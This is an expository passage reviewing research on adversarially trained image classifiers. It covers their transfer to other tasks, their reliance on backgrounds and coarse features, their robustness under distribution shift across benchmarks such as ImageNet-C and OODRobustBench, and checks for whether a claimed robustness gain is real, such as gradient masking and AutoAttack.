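A pattern that helps with only one set of images should be of little use elsewhere, so Salman and his co-authors adapted networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other classification tasks. In the simpler version, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on the activity in its last hidden layer. In the other, they continued training the whole network on the new task. For each task, they chose the best design and ℓ2 radius, then measured accuracy in separate runs so that trying many networks would not inflate the result. The table shows seven of the 12 tasks.

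| Task | Fixed network, standard | Fixed network, adversarially trained | Whole network, standard | Whole network, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
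| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

When the network's weights were kept fixed, the adversarially trained version matched or beat the standard one on all 12 tasks, although it was less accurate on ImageNet. The average gain was about 5 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR tasks. When all the weights could change, the average gain across all 12 tasks was less than 1 point.

The CIFAR pictures are unusually small. Enlarging one to ImageNet's size spreads each pixel over several new ones, so the result has no fine detail. The best training radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other tasks. To test whether resolution was the reason, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in the other datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the radius in almost the same way as it had for CIFAR. Strong adversarial training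 therefore seems to help most when the pictures in a new task lack the fine detail that standard networks use, which is a narrower advantage than having better features in general.

Insensitivity to texture doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. Adversarially trained networks also transferred better than networks trained on stylised pictures, on every dataset tested. Among networks with the same training radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and his co-authors suggest that robustness and accuracy each help, and that adversarial training increases robustness but somewhat reduces accuracy.

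However, a network that encodes backgrounds well could also transfer well, because most of these datasets consist of ordinary photographs, in which aircraft tend to appear against the sky and food on plates. Good transfer therefore does not prove that a network relies on the object.

### Backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested reliance on backgrounds directly. They called a feature "core" if it determines the right answer and "spurious" if it merely tends to accompany it. Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from inputs X with weights θ. They proved that the worst attack of size ε raises the squared error to

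$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker. For an ℓ2 attacker, it is their Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of their absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights, in whichever sense applies.

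Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal Y in the training data. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of 0.5 on each. Both options predict perfectly, but the Euclidean length of the weights is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second. ℓ2 adversarial training therefore favors using both features, because the attacker must then split its perturbation between them. If the spurious feature later stops following Y, half of the prediction will be based on a feature that is no longer reliable.

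Under an ℓ∞ attack, the weights sum to 1 whether or not they are split between the core and spurious features, so splitting them has no advantage. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same prediction and reduces the sum to one third. ℓ∞ training should therefore increase reliance on spurious features only when they are larger than the core ones. In this model, the two kinds of feature are separate inputs, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object and its colour.

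Moayeri and his co-authors then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half with ℓ2 training and half with ℓ∞. They used ImageNet-9, which sorts pictures into nine broad groups, and compared accuracy on two sets of edited pictures. One set places each object on a background from another picture of the same group, and the other uses a background from a random group. Because both sets are cut and pasted, the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger difference than the standard network of the same design. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

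Adversarially trained networks showed a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Only the last layer of each network was trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the rest was kept fixed. Putting birds in the wrong setting reduced accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the standard ones.

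Low accuracy is a possible confounder. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5 classified only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard network, and a network that recognises objects poorly may rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues did not include an underfit network as a control, as Zhang and Zhu did. However, the ℓ∞ networks were about as inaccurate as the ℓ2 networks and generally relied less on backgrounds, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In a larger network, ℓ∞ training sometimes even reduced reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues' theory does not explain.

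They also argued that adversarial training harms robustness to a data shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. Their evidence was that accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in line with clean accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, fell further. But their ImageNet-C figures covered only noise, blur and digital corruptions, and left out fog. Adversarially trained networks lost the most accuracy on fog, even though it does not move an object to a new setting. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's orientation, so it can't isolate the effect of the background.

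### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also become too insensitive to changes in its input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are small changes that alter what a picture shows without altering the network's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, so a network that still answers "3" is wrong.

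An automated method took an MNIST digit and searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, using small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then changed the original to look more like that image, and forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3), 21 of 100 changed digits looked like a different digit to at least 70% of the people who labelled them. An undefended network agreed with people's new label on 33% of those 21. Mądry's network, trained at the same radius, agreed on none of them. Its training required it to keep the original label for any change within that radius, which was wrong for these images because most people now saw a different digit.

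Even a mathematical guarantee does not prevent this. Another defence had a proof that its network would still give at least 87% of test digits their correct original label after any change within a radius of 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and people saw a different digit in 88% of them. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of this size could turn one digit into another.

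Tramèr and colleagues explain why adversarially trained networks still do well on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so some crude patterns, which they call "overly robust", predict the label very reliably. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Adding rotations and shifts to the adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network.

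This is the clearest case of a superficial statistic in Gilmer and Hendrycks's sense, but it comes from MNIST, where the usual radii are very large. For photographs, the paper gives examples but no tests. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture required a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, nearly four times the largest radius in Moayeri's study. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255, about three times the usual training radius, had reliably misled people in earlier work. Pictures within the usual radii will mostly still show the same object, so this failure should be rarer for photographs. It might not disappear, because on MNIST even training with radii below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than an undefended one.

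Tramèr and his co-authors also point to evidence in the other direction, from networks' internal activity. Researchers can easily find two pictures that look quite different to a person but produce nearly the same activity in a late layer of a standard network. Such pairs are hard to find for adversarially trained networks. These networks can therefore ignore important small changes to a picture and still separate pictures that differ a lot.

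### The detail people use

Subramanian and his co-authors measured which frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. They converted ImageNet pictures to grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one frequency band at a time. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The less noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%, the more the person or network needed that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results for the seven bands and used its width to measure how wide a range of frequencies the person or network relies on.

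For the 14 people tested, the range was one octave wide, at a medium level of detail between 28 and 56 waves across the picture. The 76 networks had ranges of 2.3 to 6 octaves, so noise that had no effect on people could still mislead the networks. Adversarial training widened the range further, and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 1 had the widest. On this measure, adversarially trained networks are less like people than standard networks are.

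This seems to contradict the evidence that adversarially trained networks ignore fine detail. But masking a frequency with noise is different from filtering it out, and Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results even for people. The low contrast of the pictures could also have widened the fitted curve, because adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures and may have needed less noise in every band to fail. The experiment did not include full-contrast pictures to separate these explanations.

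Subramanian's group suggested that networks relying on a narrower, more human range of spatial frequencies might be more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a version of this idea on networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which resist attacks somewhat better than ordinary networks. Among these networks and their controls, those that relied more on the human range were almost always more robust (rank correlation 0.98). They then trained other networks to rely on that range directly, by scrambling the other frequencies in some of the training pictures. This did not improve robustness, and in some cases reduced it. Training networks to use the lowest frequencies helped modestly. Using the same frequencies as people is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and the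 range of frequencies a network uses is a doubtful measure of how good its features are.

### Do the findings conflict?

Salman's group trained and released a collection of adversarially trained networks, and found that they transferred well and beat standard ones on stylised pictures. Moayeri's group tested networks from the same collection and found that they relied more on backgrounds than standard ones did. Both findings can be true, because a feature can withstand small perturbations without belonging to the object. For example, an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can't erase a dog's outline or the lawn in the background.

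One of Moayeri's experiments shows how much a spurious pattern can help a network withstand attacks. The researchers made most CIFAR-10 pictures in five categories redder and most in the other five greener, raising one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, far more than a typical attack could undo. They then trained networks on these pictures in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint matched the category, the better the networks did on attacked pictures tinted in the same way. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. The tint is a robust feature by Ilyas and his co-authors' definition, even though a person would ignore it and a change of lighting could reverse it.

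Reliance on backgrounds grew almost steadily with the radius, while the best radius for transfer was small on ten of the 12 tasks, so some of the benefit may be available with little added reliance on backgrounds. The effect probably also depends on the training images. In another test, Moayeri's group added noise either to the object or to its surroundings. ℓ∞ training made networks relatively more sensitive to the surroundings when there were ten broad categories, but not when there were 1,000 narrow ones. The group suggests that a background is less useful for identifying a category when many categories share it. If so, adversarial training should do less harm on datasets where the same objects appear in many different settings.

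## Does the pattern hold for real photographs and for large recent models?

The fog in ImageNet-C comes from a computer program, and most of the adversarially trained networks that failed in it are small by current standards. Researchers have also run large collections of models on pictures from other sources. Five test sets for ImageNet classifiers come up repeatedly:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the original ImageNet test set, with 10,000 new photographs in each of its versions.
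- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A has photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other websites. Its makers kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 categories.

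An adversarially trained model can mislabel these pictures when nobody has tampered with them, or it can label them correctly but no longer resist attacks on them.

### Accuracy on new pictures

Taori and colleagues surveyed 204 ImageNet models, of which 78 had standard training and 86 had some treatment meant to make them more robust. Among the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well (r² = 0.95). The researchers could therefore check whether a treated model did better on new photographs than a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would. They call this difference effective robustness.

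On ImageNetV2, adversarial training made almost no difference to effective robustness. Six adversarially trained networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 48% to 68%, all scored between 0.1 points below the prediction and 1.4 points above it. They were less accurate than standard networks of similar design by about as much on the new photographs as on the old ones, with no extra penalty like the one in fog. Across all the models without standard training, resistance to attack had no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = −0.05) and a weak negative one on ObjectNet (r = −0.26).

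Adversarial training helped more with the small changes between frames of a video. To pass this test, a classifier had to correctly label a frame and all of its similar neighbouring frames, of which there were up to 20. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than a standard ResNet-50, by 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, because their clean accuracy was lower to begin with.

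The video results also show something like the trade-off between noise and fog. On the first set, models that resisted attacks better than expected also did better across neighbouring frames (correlation 0.84), while models that handled fog or low contrast better than expected did worse (−0.59 and −0.61). The adversarially trained networks probably produce these correlations, since they are stable under small changes and weak in fog.

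The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R. A network trained with PGD and fitted with denoising layers scored 22.7 points above the prediction and 5.7 points above the same network without either change. The paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R often lack the natural texture of the objects they depict, so the gain fits Zhang and Zhu's finding that adversarially trained networks perform better when texture is missing.

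For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) analysed the downloadable models in its leaderboard's collection, which then held 39 networks trained for ℓ∞ attacks and 17 for ℓ2 attacks. It tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a re-collected test set called CIFAR-10.1, and CINIC-10, which takes pictures of the same categories from a different source. Networks with higher adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three. This is weak evidence that adversarial training helps, because nearly all the networks had it, and those that resisted attacks best were often the most accurate on clean images too. On CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained networks tended to beat standard training, especially those trained for ℓ2 attacks, in line with what Ford's and Kireev's groups found.

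Croce and his co-authors also tested the networks on pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories, such as house numbers and close-ups of textures. A good classifier should be less confident about these. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were worse than standard networks at telling them apart from familiar pictures, while networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were about as good as standard networks.

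### The same design trained both ways

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The models include convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, which apply small filters across a picture, and transformers, such as ViT and Swin, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained on perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The last column gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, measured on 1,000 pictures.

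| Network and training | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE on ImageNet-C | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.9% | 63.3% | 17.9% | 35.4% | 23.0% | 76.7 | – |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1% | 53.0% | 9.1% | 40.3% | 21.8% | 84.7 | 34.1% |
| ViT-B, standard | 75.8% | 61.6% | 13.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 65.7 | – |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 73.4% | 60.4% | 12.7% | 50.7% | 35.7% | 63.4 | 49.7% |
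| Swin-B, standard | 83.4% | 72.3% | 25.5% | 46.6% | 32.4% | 54.4 | – |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.8% | 64.5% | 15.5% | 53.5% | 39.3% | 60.7 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 84.3% | 74.2% | 27.1% | 53.5% | 40.1% | 44.6 | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 66.2% | 17.7% | 59.4% | 45.1% | 59.3 | 60.1% |

Liu and his co-authors concluded that each design has a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with other changes. The table supports this for photographs. Adversarial training lowered Swin-B's accuracy by 6.6 points on the original test set, 7.8 on ImageNetV2 and 10 on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues had also found an extra loss on ObjectNet. Accuracy usually rose on renditions and sketches. Liu's group took this as evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, but noted that the advantage does not extend to unusual viewpoints or uncommon objects.

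Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A falls from 35.8% to 13.1%. This seems to be the worst damage on any of the test sets, but the way ImageNet-A's makers chose the pictures exaggerates such losses. Taori and his co-authors found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 perform close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy above that level adds at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A network that loses a few points of clean accuracy will therefore probably lose many more on ImageNet-A, whatever the reason for the loss.

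ViT-B is an exception, because adversarial training improved its mCE and barely reduced its ObjectNet accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as extra training data for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. But the standard ViT-B is a weak baseline, with 75.8% clean accuracy. Another ViT-B in the survey was first trained to fill in hidden patches of images, then trained normally. It scored 83.6% on clean images and 24.9% on ObjectNet, with an mCE of 50.6, all much better than the adversarially trained version. The two models were nearly equal on ImageNet-R.

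### What existing models can't settle

Whether the adversarially trained Swin-B looks more robust to corruptions depends on which standard network it is compared with. A standard ResNet-101 has almost the same clean accuracy, 77.3% against the Swin-B's 76.8%. The Swin-B is 1.2 points behind this ResNet on ImageNetV2 and 3.6 behind on ObjectNet, but nearly 15 points ahead on ImageNet-R. Its mCE is also lower, 60.7 against 70.4, so it looks more robust to corruptions than the ResNet, although it looked less robust than a standard Swin-B.

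Neither comparison isolates adversarial training. The two Swin-Bs differ in clean accuracy, which affects every other score. The Swin-B and the ResNet-101 differ in design, size and training recipe. Two networks of the same design can also have quite different recipes. A standard Wide ResNet-50, for example, has a clean accuracy of 78.5% in Taori's survey and 81.5% in Liu's. Liu's group trained many of the adversarial networks but took most of the standard ones from other sources, so some of the differences within a pair may not be due to adversarial training.

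The surveys also include few networks trained at the small radii that worked best against corruptions in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, because leaderboards rank networks by their robustness at a fixed, larger radius. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Separating these effects requires experiments like Kireev's, which change one setting and hold the rest fixed.

### Whether resistance to attack survives

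An adversarially trained network may have to handle bad weather and an attack at the same time. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well 706 models handle such combinations, using 187 models from earlier work and the rest their own. For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four test sets of pictures from other sources and the 15 standard corruptions at five severities. They then attacked these images with the kind of attack each network had been trained against. AutoAttack would have taken too long for about 60,000 evaluations, so they used a method that is roughly 32 times faster and gives similar results.

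The pattern holds for resistance to attack as well as for accuracy. On corrupted images, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 for ImageNet networks. In the first group, the average loss was 30 points in fog and 32 in low contrast, compared with 9 on Gaussian noise. A network that resists attacks on half of ordinary pictures would resist them on about a fifth of foggy ones. Sun and colleagues found something similar for guaranteed robustness, which shrank most on low-frequency corruptions.

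Some of this loss is hard to avoid at low contrast, because the differences between the picture's pixels shrink while the limit on the attacker's changes stays the same.

The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The scores for shifted pictures give equal weight to the corruptions and to the pictures from other sources.

| Network | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
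|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, with synthetic images | 92.4% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 42.3% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, with synthetic images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18 from Kireev's group | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The last two rows show two of the best methods for corrupted images. Kireev's network had a mild form of adversarial training, and CARD-Deck combines compressed networks. Both beat the PGD-trained networks on shifted images, but almost any attack at the standard radius of 8/255 defeats them. So a network can be accurate under a shift without resisting attacks, and adversarial training at the strength that works well for corruptions is far too weak to protect against attacks at that radius.

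Networks also keep less of their resistance to attack than of their accuracy when the pictures shift. The larger Wide ResNet keeps 82% of its clean accuracy but 63% of its adversarial accuracy. Li and colleagues warn of diminishing returns, because networks with higher adversarial accuracy lose more percentage points under a shift. They don't always lose a larger share, however. One of the weakest networks on the list falls from 43.3% to 25.3% adversarial accuracy, so it keeps only 58%, compared with the Wide ResNet's 63%.

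A model that resists attacks on clean images may not resist them on noisy ones. HAT, a training method designed to preserve more clean accuracy, lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, about five times the average loss. Networks trained with AutoAugment had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li's group did not find out why. HAT ranks 22nd on ordinary CIFAR-10 images under attack but 57th when the ranking includes distribution-shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

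Those unfamiliar attacks are another way the test can differ from training. Resistance to one pixel-norm attack was a fairly good predictor of resistance to attacks with a larger radius or a different norm (R² above 0.7). But for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it barely predicted resistance to attacks that move pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

### How far progress on ordinary images carries over

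For most shifts, adversarial accuracy on the original test set predicts adversarial accuracy on the new one along a nearly straight line, with R² above 0.9. The fit is looser for noise, fog, low contrast and ImageNet-A. Li and his co-authors used the slope of each line to estimate how much of an improvement on the original test set carries over. For ImageNet networks tested on foggy pictures, the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points in adversarial accuracy on the original pictures becomes a gain of about 1 point on the foggy ones.

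They also extended the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect adversarial accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under ℓ∞ attacks on shifted pictures, its accuracy would be 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These ceilings are rough, because the best ImageNet network in Liu's survey reaches only 62.3% on ordinary pictures. The line extends far beyond any existing network, and a new training method could produce networks that don't follow it. The slope for fog is firmer evidence because it describes existing networks of many sizes and recipes, though the loose fit makes its exact value uncertain. It suggests that the usual ways of improving networks have done very little for attacked pictures in fog.

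### Larger networks and more data

The two Wide ResNets in the previous table share a training method, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. The larger one scored 0.8 points higher on clean pictures, 1.0 on shifted ones, 3.4 under attack, and 2.1 under attack and shift together. Li and colleagues found the same pattern more generally: larger networks had higher adversarial accuracy under a shift, and it was somewhat higher than expected from their results on ordinary pictures. Extra training images had both effects too, and synthetic images worked about as well as real ones. Among the designs they tested, vision transformers did best relative to the prediction.

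Size may help because small networks can't learn to classify some pictures robustly. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for training pictures that all 60 adversarially trained networks of a given design got wrong. They found 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a Wide ResNet. All three designs were trained on the same pictures, so bad labels or damaged images can't be the only reason the small networks failed on more of them.

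Larger adversarially trained networks handle corruptions better than smaller ones, but so do larger standard networks. In Liu's survey, the mCE of adversarially trained ConvNeXts falls from 63.5 (small) to 61.2 (medium) and 59.3 (large). Adversarial training adds 14.0, 14.4 and 14.7 points of mCE at those sizes, so the penalty does not shrink as ConvNeXts grow. In Swin transformers the penalty falls from 8.0 points (small) to 6.3 (medium), and in ResNets it rises and then falls. Architecture matters more than size. The large Swin has an mCE of 56.6 after adversarial training, better than the 69.3 of a standard ResNet-152 with about the same clean accuracy.

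These averages can't show whether the larger networks are still weak in fog and low contrast, but there is some reason to expect that they are. Liu and colleagues removed fine detail from pictures until each network began to fail. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet and of the transformers ViT, Swin and XCiT needed less fine detail than their standard counterparts. If relying on coarse patterns causes the losses in fog, as Yin and colleagues proposed, adversarially trained transformers should have the same problem.

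### CLIP and other models trained on pictures with text

CLIP and similar models have a different robustness profile from adversarially trained networks. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model keeps on other test sets. Three models kept more than 90% on natural shifts, and all three were trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs. No model kept that much on artificial shifts, such as noise, blur and stylised pictures.

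Two ResNet-50s in their results have almost opposite strengths. CLIP's version kept 71% of its accuracy on natural shifts and 40% on artificial ones. A version trained on adversarial images with strong added noise kept 39% and 65%, respectively. Measuring the share of accuracy kept makes both networks look more robust than they are. The adversarially trained network got only 44% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, so it had less accuracy to lose. CLIP wasn't trained specifically on ImageNet, so there is less reason for its accuracy to drop on pictures from elsewhere. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by scoring alone, and it fits Taori's finding that varied training data improved accuracy on new photographs more than any treatment aimed at robustness.

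Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches, with poor results. They took CLIP's image encoder, the part that processes pictures, and trained it adversarially on ImageNet. It reached 69.0% accuracy on clean images and 42.8% under AutoAttack, while the same transformer design trained adversarially from scratch reached 74.7% and 49.7%. The training curves suggested that adversarial training had largely rebuilt the encoder, which Liu's group attribute to separating it from the text it had learned with. They tried only one training recipe, and one that changed the encoder more slowly might keep more of what CLIP had learned.

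They got slightly better results with ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million pictures in about 21,000 categories. In a standard Swin-B, ordinary pretraining on this set raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 46.6% to 59.1% and lowered mCE from 54.4 to 43.6. When adversarial training followed, the same pretraining raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and adversarial accuracy by 0.1, although the network learned faster. Li's group found much more benefit from extra images, probably because the networks in their survey used them during adversarial training itself. Adversarial training may remove patterns that a network learned only in pretraining.

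## How can one tell whether a robustness gain is real?

The adversarially trained Swin-B in the previous section looks more robust to corruptions than one standard network and less robust than another, so the choice of comparison can mislead. Researchers have also run attacks that were too weak, reported averages that hid large losses, and tuned their methods on the test images. Each of the five checks below addresses an error from published work, and they appear in the order someone might apply them to a new result.

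### Was the attack strong enough?

Measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper limit on a classifier's true robustness, and the worst overestimates come from gradient masking. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks a classifier by following the gradient of the loss, so a defence can block the attack by making the gradient uninformative, even though perturbations that fool the classifier still exist.

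Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 114, 115 and 116 all become 128, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who lowers 115 by the permitted 8 levels gets 107, which rounds to 96, so the classifier's input changes by 32 levels.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such gradients "shattered" and describes two other ways to mask them. A defence can change the image or the network at random, so that the gradient differs on every run. It can also feed a network's output back in as input many times, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) developed a way round each type of masking and used these methods to defeat seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading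 machine-learning conference. For example, an attacker can get round rounding by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were not there, and can get round randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs.

An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Adaptive attacks had become standard by 2020, but many were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

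An automatic test is still a useful minimum, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard one. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

1. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual training loss.
2. The second is the same search with a loss based on the gaps between the network's output scores. A network can flatten the usual loss by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but this has no effect on the second loss.
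3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't need a gradient at all.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran these attacks on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, adversarial accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points.

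AutoAttack is less reliable for some types of defence. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a complete list. Their software also flags doubtful AutoAttack results, and they invite researchers to try adaptive attacks on the listed models.

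Some results suggest that a robustness gain may not be real. If the attacker may change every pixel to any value, accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a small network kept 16% accuracy under one such attack, so the attack must have been failing. A defence is also suspect if it withstands attacks that use its own gradients but fails against attacks that should be weaker. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this in a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The defence did well when attackers computed gradients through the compression step, but failed when they used a substitute network's gradients or no gradients.

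*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a finding that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. But adversarial training has generally held up under stronger tests. For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench in 2021, all adversarially trained, adding another attack to AutoAttack lowered adversarial accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

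### A cheap check with random noise

Ford and colleagues proposed measuring a defence's accuracy in Gaussian noise, a check that needs no attack. Their formula, which assumes a flat decision boundary, implies that this accuracy should improve if the defence has really moved errors further from the original images.

They measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a neural network, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None improved accuracy, so this simple test would have given reason to doubt all of them before anyone devised a special attack.

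The check can also wrongly flag a real gain. Mądry's MNIST network, which apparently treats every pixel as black or white, resists small ℓ∞ perturbations but does worse than a standard network on noisy images. Treating pixels this way makes the decision boundary far from flat, so the reasoning behind the check doesn't apply.

The results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* include what looks like another false alarm. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 58.5% adversarial accuracy, compared with 18.1% for a standard one. Yet it did worse than the standard one on the benchmark's Gaussian noise, perhaps partly because the benchmark's images are compressed, so it is safer to add the noise in memory.

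Doing well on noisy images doesn't prove much about adversarial robustness either. Training on Gaussian noise roughly doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images, but raised its adversarial accuracy at the same tiny radius to only 28.1%. A poor result on noisy images is best treated as a reason to test the defence with stronger attacks.

### How much of the change comes from clean accuracy?

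Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which tends to lower accuracy on altered images too. Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues used in their survey, allows for this. For a model f, it is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is acc_shift − β(acc_clean), where acc_shift is accuracy under the distribution shift, acc_clean is clean accuracy, and β(x) is the expected accuracy under the shift for a standard model with clean accuracy x. The estimate of β comes from a line fitted to the results of many standard models. If standard models with 70% clean accuracy typically score 55% on a set of new photographs, a treated model with the same clean accuracy that scores 58% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

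A good fit needs many standard models. With only two networks, a simpler measure is the share of clean accuracy that each one keeps on corrupted images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, the standard ResNet-50 scored 75.2% on clean images and 39.2% on ImageNet-C, so it kept 52% of its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained one scored 60.5% and 29.1%, so it kept 48%.

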